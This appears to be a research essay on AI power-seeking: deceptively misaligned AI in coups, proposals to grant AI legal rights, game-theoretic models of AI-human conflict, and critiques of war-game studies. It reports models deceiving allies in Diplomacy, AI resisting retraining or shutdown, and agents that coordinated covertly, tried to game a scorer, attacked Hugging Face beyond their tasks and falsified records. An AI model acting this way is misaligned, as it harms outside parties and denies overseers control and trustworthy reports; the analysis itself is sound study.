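All three routes to a coup assume the AI does what its controller wants. But the AI could be "deceptively misaligned", meaning it has other goals and hides them. Forethought expects a coup with such an AI might succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself.

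This lowers the value of trying. In the earlier example, a company earned 40 units by lawful trade and would have 90 after a successful takeover. Let *p* be its chance of winning and *q* the chance that its AI stays loyal afterwards. If disloyalty costs the company everything, and it values every unit equally, a takeover pays only if

*p* × *q* × 90 > 40.

With an 80% chance of winning, the company needs to be more than 56% confident in its AI. If it values resources by their square root, it needs to be more than 83% confident. (The formula treats lawful trade as safe, but a disloyal AI could endanger that income too.)

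Replacing people with AI also makes disloyalty harder to notice. A sultan who distrusted his guards could ask his officials about them, but a chief executive who had replaced every engineer with AI would have to ask the AI itself whether it was loyal. If he had told it to hide one loyalty from everyone else, he could hardly be sure that it wasn't hiding another from him.

The economist Joshua Gans applied similar reasoning to an AI acting for itself in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. To take resources from people who resist, it would have to become good at gaining power, and Gans supposes it would do this by creating another AI that specialised in gaining power. But a specialist strong enough to take resources from people could also take them from the paperclip-maker. The paperclip-maker would therefore face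 the same control problem that people have with AI, and it might choose not to create the specialist.

In terms of the formula, Gans describes an AI with a low *q*. His argument depends on how the AI improves itself. If it could add the new skills to its own mind, or delegate to exact copies with the same goal, it might face no threat from a helper. It might also be better than people at giving other systems the goals it wanted, since it could study its own workings and run millions of tests. If it expected people to shut it down soon, it would have little to gain from acting lawfully, so even an unreliable helper could be worth the risk.

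Delegation is an obstacle, but probably a temporary one. An AI that could solve the control problem would lose this reason for restraint, and by then it might also be much more powerful. Gans's argument does not apply to an AI that people built to seek power. He suggests that people who build such an AI may be a greater danger than the paperclip-making AI.

### Bargaining with AI systems

If AI systems have goals of their own, people could try to make peace more attractive to them than fighting. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving them legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The proposal concerns AI of "moderate power", which has some chance of defeating people but could also lose.

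Under current law, AI systems are property. An owner who finds that its AI has unwanted goals will want to retrain or replace it, and the AI will want to stop this. Salib and Goldstein treat both retraining and replacement as attacks by people on the AI. They assume that any attack, by either side, aims at permanent victory, because a partly defeated opponent could strike back.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
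|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, though both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful. This prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, peace could last as long as each side trusted the other to keep it.

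Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can. A right not to be deleted helps in some cases. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it less badly, leaving it with perhaps 1,500 and themselves with 3,500. The AI would then obey, because rebelling against people who were ready for it would get it only 1,000.

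But this peace is fragile. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. But if they left it alone, it would attack.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. The two sides couldn't sign a contract not to fight, since no court would survive the fight to enforce it, but courts could enforce each small deal.

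Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more deals, but that isn't always right. If each deal counts for a fraction δ of the one before, trading forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With δ at 0.99, endless trade is worth just 300. The outcome depends on how much trade each side expects in a year. At 300 deals a year, a party would prefer trade if it valued next year at least 82% as much as this one.

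The model also fixes the winner's payoff from war at 5,000, although the winner could keep using what it captured. If victory brought the AI 5,000 and then 4 more each round, while trade brought only 3 per round, trade would never catch up. The result also depends on people continuing to produce something that machines can't produce more cheaply, as with Thompson's patient thief.

Even when trade is worth more than victory, both sides might attack out of fear. A side that trades with an attacker gets nothing, so each must be confident enough that the other will be peaceful before it trades.

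| Deals each side expects | Value of trading | Confidence needed that the other side won't attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Trade that is only slightly better than war therefore gives very little security. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting AI systems rights early, while they are still too weak to be dangerous. People would then be paying for work they could have taken for nothing, which would be good evidence that they meant to cooperate. But a later government could repeal those rights, and an AI that understood politics would know this.

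Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by helping it to get rich. To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law might require AI systems to record how they use computing power, and could forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. If an AI owned property, courts could also fine it for small offences instead of relying on the threat of deletion.

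Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with war. In a later experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. These findings are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about AI because neither side in those conflicts could copy the other's workers.

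### More than two parties

Salib and Goldstein treat people as one player and AI systems as another, though this assumption fits people less well than AI systems. In defense of treating AI systems as one player, they argue that millions of copies with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker, and that the first human-level AI might attract the investment that would otherwise have gone to its competitors.

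The company that owns an AI usually decides whether to shut it down. Suppose replacing a partly misaligned system would earn the company 10 units, but carry a 1% chance of provoking a conflict that did 3,000 units of damage to people. The expected damage is 30 units, so people as a whole should leave the system alone or make a deal with it. But if the company would bear only a hundredth of the damage, its own expected loss is 0.3 units, and it goes ahead. Salib and Goldstein make the same point without numbers, noting that the owner gets the benefits of a shutdown while others bear most of the risk.

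Having many governments can also make peace harder. If ten governments each have a 95% chance of respecting AI rights, and a breach by any of them would start a war, the chance that all ten comply is about 60%. An AI that expected 2,000 deals would still choose peace. With twenty governments, the chance falls to 36%, and the same AI would attack. This calculation is too pessimistic if the AI could move its business out of a country that violated its rights, as people can in Thompson's model of rival territories.

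Having many AI systems can make peace easier. Suppose there are five, with different goals, and each gets 3,000 units from peace. One of them could gain 5,000 by attacking people if the other four stood aside, but would get nothing if they helped people defend themselves. It should attack only if it thinks the others are more than 60% likely to stand aside. They might, because each would rather leave the fighting to the rest. If a system would lose 200 units by defending people and 3,000 from a successful attack, it should help only if its help raises the chance of stopping the attack by more than about 7 percentage points.

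### Whether AI systems would side with each other or with people

In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya argues that several superintelligent systems will exist in different countries, and that each will need protection from the others as well as from people. If the law gave all of them property and a right not to be deleted, they would share an interest in joining people to stop any system that tried to take over. They could also react as fast as that system, which people alone could not.

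AI systems might instead cooperate against human control, because owners could shut any of them down. They might all want to end that control first and settle their differences afterwards. They might also find it easier to make deals with each other than with people if they could inspect each other's code, as Clifton describes.

A simple example suggests that the outcome depends on who is strongest. Suppose two AI systems have different goals, and people are the third party. Any two can together defeat the third, and the stronger of the two survivors then defeats the weaker.

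| Strength of AI A | Strength of AI B | Strength of people | Who ends up in control if anyone is eliminated | Who should stand together to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10 | 48 | People, unless they are eliminated first | The two AIs |
| 48 | 42 | 10 | AI A, unless it is eliminated first | AI B and people |

In the first row, AI B is safer if AI A survives, because if it helped people defeat AI A, they would then be free to shut down AI B as well. In the second row, AI B has reason to protect people, because without them it would be alone with a stronger rival. AI systems might therefore support each other while people are strongest, and the weaker ones might start to support people once an AI is strongest. But a weak AI might not survive long enough to change sides, and people might not trust it if it did.

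This kind of balance is also unstable if anyone can win alone. Once AI A's strength passes 50, it can win whatever the other two do. People who relied on rivalry between AI systems would need to keep any one system from getting that far ahead, even one that was helping them.

The example assumes that AI A threatens AI B as much as people do. If the two had similar goals, AI B would lose little by letting AI A win, and if they were copies of one system, it might lose nothing. The disagreement is therefore largely about how similar AI systems will be. Companies train them by similar methods on much of the same text, which could give them similar goals. Sekatskaya points out that this text is the record of human culture, so AI systems may also start out valuing some of the same things as people, which could make them better allies for us as well as for each other.

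People may also be divided. Salib and Goldstein note that two AIs that faithfully served hostile groups would be in conflict with each other, even though neither was misaligned. A misaligned AI could also benefit from a human faction that had legal authority, money and access to data centres. In return, the AI could offer the faction skill and an obedient workforce.

Sekatskaya thinks that AI systems with rights would refuse to be tools for people acting in bad faith, because they would make only deals that suited their own aims. That would give some protection against a faction that had nothing to offer them. But a faction planning a coup could offer an AI more freedom or computing power than any lawful employer would, and an AI with the right to choose its partners could accept. The faction would then depend on the AI for soldiers, officials and advice, and would have nobody else to help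 it if the AI broke the agreement.

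## How AI agents have behaved when they could cooperate or coerce

No AI system has yet had a realistic chance of dominating anyone, so predictions about what one would do are mostly theoretical. Researchers have put existing models in charge of imaginary governments and recorded whether they bargain, threaten or attack. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked a real company.

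Much of this research follows Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Later studies use newer models and longer games.

### The Greenland simulation

In the preprint *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) turned the American campaign to acquire Greenland into a game. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, so the dispute sets NATO's strongest member against a weaker one.

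Each game had six players: the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. A different model from a pool of eight played each role. The pool had four American models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three Chinese models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2) and one European model (Mistral Large 3). In each of five rounds, the players saw what had happened so far and chose simultaneously from eight actions. They could make an offer, appeal to an institution such as the UN, appeal to values or law, or concede. The other four actions counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements, and threatening to leave or weaken an alliance.

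Some games had no special framing. In others, the prompt presented American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility (the coercive framing), stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future (the legal framing), or mixed the two.

In the games played in English, escalations made up 10.7% of actions without special framing, 28.6% with the coercive framing and 10.9% with the legal framing. All eight models escalated more under the coercive framing, but by very different amounts. On an index that also counts broken commitments and norm violations, Claude's score rose by 0.015 and Kimi's by 0.183.

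These percentages combine all six roles. A Danish player who sends ships to defend Greenland counts as escalating just as much as an American player who threatens to seize it. So the increase alone doesn't show that models playing the United States became more coercive.

The study also gives limited support to Adl and Williams's conclusion that legal framing can offset coercive framing. The legal and coercive prompts were separate conditions, and the legal prompt made almost no difference compared with no framing. A mixed condition, which combined the two, could show whether legal framing restrains a model that also receives coercive framing, but none of the four main tests compares it with the coercive condition.

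Escalation fell from 22.2% to 16.1% when Russia's prompt made it a spoiler that benefited from division in NATO, although the study's theory predicted a rise. An obvious troublemaker may have given the others a reason to show restraint.

### Peaceful acquisition and a problem with the data

Adl and Williams also looked for games in which the United States got its way without pressure. They called an acquisition peaceful only if the American player never escalated against Denmark, Greenland or everyone at once. Denmark or Greenland also had to concede, or the two together had to give up about as much as a concession was worth.

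The analysis excluded 524 of the 3,604 completed games because in those games a model had failed to respond and the software had automatically made a cooperative offer for it. Of the remaining 3,080 games, 58 (1.9%) ended in peaceful acquisition.

| Model playing the United States | Clean games | Peaceful acquisitions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 441 | 32 | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 281 | 17 | 6.0% |
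| Kimi K2.6 | 434 | 9 | 2.1% |
| The other five models | 1,924 | 0 | 0% |

In 49 of the 58 games, the American player dealt only with Denmark and never addressed Greenland directly, so "peaceful" doesn't mean that Greenland consented. As this report uses the term, a deal made without the Greenlanders' involvement would not be a voluntary alliance with them.

A more serious problem is that many of the games weren't played by AI models. Adl and Williams kept 3,615 game files, including 11 reruns, but their own classifier labels only 2,185 as real. It attributes 1,160 to a mock adapter, a program that produces artificial responses in place of a model's, and labels 270 as uncertain. No game in Danish or Chinese was labelled real, yet those two languages account for 49 of the 58 peaceful acquisitions. The 2,037 clean games in English included 9 peaceful acquisitions, or 0.4%.

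Removing failed responses made this worse. The removed games were all in English, so the share in Danish and Chinese rose from 29% to 34%.

The finding about three models may also be an artefact. DeepSeek and Claude together made 49 peaceful acquisitions, the same number as were made in Danish and Chinese together, while Kimi made nine, the same number as were made in English. This could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, only Kimi made peaceful acquisitions in English. All 32 of DeepSeek's successes also followed the same sequence of five actions, which looks more like a script than the output of a model whose settings allowed its responses to vary.

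Adl and Williams call the comparisons between languages exploratory and base their main tests on English. But the English sample includes 387 mock or uncertain games, about 15% of the total. If these were spread evenly across the framings, they could explain at most 15 points of the 18-point rise in escalation under the coercive framing. The framing therefore probably had some effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

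The paper acknowledges other limits. Coverage of the 3,840 planned games was less complete in Danish and Chinese. No people played the same game for comparison, and five rounds are too few for much trust or reputation to develop. Different payoffs or action labels might also have changed the results.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Adl and Williams also tried to work out what each model cared about. They assumed that a model gives each action a value:

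value = α × own gain + β × reciprocity − γ × inequality − δ × norm violation − η × broken commitments

The Greek letters are weights. A high α means the model gives its own gain high priority, and a high δ means it strongly avoids breaking norms. The reciprocity term rewards players who have just cooperated and punishes those who have just escalated.

The probability of choosing an action is then proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If a model makes offers three times as often as it applies economic pressure, the value of an offer must be about 1.1 higher, since *e* to the power of 1.1 is about 3. A computer searches for the five weights that make all the model's choices most likely. Claude's δ was 4.64 and Kimi's was −1.17, which is consistent with a slight preference for breaking norms in Kimi's case.

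When Adl and Williams tested the method on artificial data with known weights, the average error was between 56% and 106% of the range of possible values. They therefore rely on the signs of the weights and the ranking of models, not on exact numbers.

The weights also failed an important test. Under the game's theory, cooperation should be possible if 3β + 4γ is greater than α. All eight models meet this condition, and Kimi meets it by the widest margin (20.6 against 2.2), yet Kimi was the most escalatory model. The weights summarise how models chose in this game, but there is little evidence that they would predict choices in another.

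### Foreign-policy advice and nuclear crises

Adl and Williams plan to check their weights against a benchmark by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, in which models advise a government by choosing between two or three options. Its 400 scenarios cover escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and become 66,473 questions when different countries take the roles.

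Jensen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024, all now obsolete. The models differed significantly only on escalation. GPT-4o was the least escalatory, while Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models were the most. In scenarios with three options, the smaller Llama recommended using force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one. Three models recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half of the two-option scenarios, but no model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia.

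The models' recommendations also depended on the options offered. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was no force, but mostly chose threats when they were available. Every model chose cooperation more than 75% of the time for each of the five main countries. But each question stood alone, so the models never had to respond to the consequences of their earlier advice.

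Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides publicly announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

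At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and alerts. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Three games ended in full nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents escalated to full nuclear war.

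GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when games had a deadline. It was restrained in its four open-ended games against other models and lost them all. In eight games with a deadline, it won six and used nuclear weapons in all eight. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th. A developer that tested it only without deadlines might have considered it safe.

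These numbers are small, and Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. The prompts also encouraged some of the behaviour. In every game about a shift in power, models argued for acting before it was too late, as Powell's account of preventive war would predict, but one prompt had already supplied that reasoning by saying "this opportunity may not come again".

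People might also be more willing to use nuclear weapons in a game than in reality, but this probably doesn't explain the whole result. In a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne summarises, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China.

### Diplomacy and bargaining

Other games give models more reason to cooperate. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and nothing enforces their promises. Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 online games against people in 2022 and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. In 2025, Alex Duffy and colleagues at the media company Every reported on games played among 18 language models. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived its allies. In one game, it gained Claude Opus 4's support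 by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then eliminated Opus.

Lying is part of Diplomacy, so this shows that models can deceive an ally when deception helps them win. It is weak evidence about whether they would deceive an ally when their instructions reward honesty.

Another study, by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025), had AI models play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. Across almost 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. Claude adapted more flexibly to its opponents.

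Models also make concessions when a game rewards them for reaching agreements. Crystal Qian and colleagues compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a trading game. The models gained about as much overall as the people, but they made more conciliatory offers, which other players rarely rejected. These models were older than the ones in Payne's crises, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that Payne's models refused to concede partly because they were playing embattled national leaders.

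### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of them, each supposed to work alone, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what followed. They had access to agents' messages and private reasoning as investigators for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. (Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.)

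About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to cheat. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although they recognised this was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One decided to delegate work instead of doing everything itself, and sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often delegated parts of their own work. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to this organiser. Agents also developed signals for pausing or vetoing work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments because the results would help the group.

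This is much stronger evidence of coordination than the games provide, because the agents formed a group without being told to. A common obstacle was enough to make them cooperate, even though they ran on different models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

The agents pursued the score OpenAI had asked them to achieve but ignored its limits on how to achieve it. A leader who wanted an AI workforce with undivided loyalty would have to worry about the same problem, since agents that focus only on a goal may pursue it without regard for who set it.

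The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would reject those answers as cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented a check for such cheating, so the agents probably didn't need the attack to achieve their own goal.

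The break-even rule helps explain why cheating was attractive. An agent with an impossible task was certain to fail if it followed the rules, so if only its score mattered, even a small chance of cheating successfully was better. This gave the agents a reason to break rules, but not to dominate anyone. They were trying to pass a test, and the investigators don't describe a plan to keep control of Hugging Face or to gain lasting power over people.

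The incident can't show how common such behaviour is. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the message board, and many may never have found it. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, agents had falsified records, though only on a small scale.

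METR wants future investigations to establish whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The second question matters because, as researchers told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra called the Hugging Face incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

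### How far role-play predicts real conduct

If role-play revealed stable preferences, models from the same developer should usually behave similarly in different games. The evidence for this is mixed.

| Developer | Jensen and colleagues' advice benchmark | Payne's nuclear crises | Greenland simulation in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: among the less escalatory models | Claude Sonnet 4: used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games | Claude Opus 4.7: smallest response to coercive framing |
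| OpenAI | GPT-4o: least escalatory | GPT-5.2: 64% | GPT-5.4: second smallest |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: often chose force if threats weren't an option | Gemini 3 Flash: 79% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: third smallest |

Claude looks restrained in two of the studies and hawkish in the other. The studies tested different versions of Claude, so its training may have changed its behaviour. The games also differ, and in Payne's the models' task was to win a contest over territory. Nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the game without running the same versions through all three games.

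Adl and Williams say that their weights describe how a model responds to a particular role, not the psychology of a real leader. A model playing an American president may just be imitating how people write about American presidents. It loses nothing when a city is destroyed in the scenario, and it may detect that the scenario is fictional. This could make it more aggressive than it would be in reality, but a model that infers that researchers are judging its character might also behave better than usual.

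The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can do harm even when they know they are being tested. The agents knew that a program would score their work, but the attack was real. The incident also shows that a simulation with a fixed list of actions can leave out many things an agent might do. A player in the Greenland simulation can choose economic pressure or a concession, but it can't secretly contact the other players or tamper with the scoring.

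Role-play experiments are most informative about the advice AI gives. A minister who asks a chatbot whether to send warships will get the same kind of text that researchers get, so deadlines, framing and missing options could easily affect that advice too. For agents that act on their own, the experiments help identify conditions worth worrying about, such as a deadline combined with certain defeat. But they are a poor guide to how often such agents would use force, and they provide almost no evidence about whether an agent would seek dominance if nobody had given it a rival to defeat.

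### An experiment that would test this better

A better experiment would give agents real work in a sealed environment and let opportunities for cooperation or coercion arise from it. For example, several agents could each have to finish a software project over a few days, without enough computing time for all of them. An agent could buy time from another (voluntary exchange), privately reward the assistant that managed another agent's account (co-optation), or threaten to sabotage another agent's project (coercion). The instructions would set limits on acceptable conduct but wouldn't suggest any of these methods.

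Researchers could then vary the incentives. Suppose seizing all the computing time would be worth 90 units to an agent and failing would be worth nothing. With a 60% chance of success, an attempt would have an expected value of 54 units. An agent that cared only about its expected gain would attack if honest trade would bring it 10 or 40 units, but not if trade would bring it 70. An agent that held back in all three cases would either have some inhibition against coercion or suspect a trap.

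The agents' behavior would be most revealing after they had enough computing time to finish their projects. An agent that had coerced others only to complete its task would then have no reason to continue. If it kept gaining control over them, that would be much better evidence that it wanted dominance than anything in the Hugging Face incident.

The same models and a group of people should also play a written version of the situation. If the models that used coercion in the written game were also the ones that used it at work, role-play would be a useful warning. Researchers would need about 300 runs of each model in each condition, far more than Payne's 21 games, to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

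Even this experiment could miss an AI system that wanted to dominate people but was waiting for a good opportunity, because such a system would have no reason to reveal itself for the sake of a few hours of computing time. To test it directly, researchers would have to convince it that it had a real chance of taking power, without giving it one.
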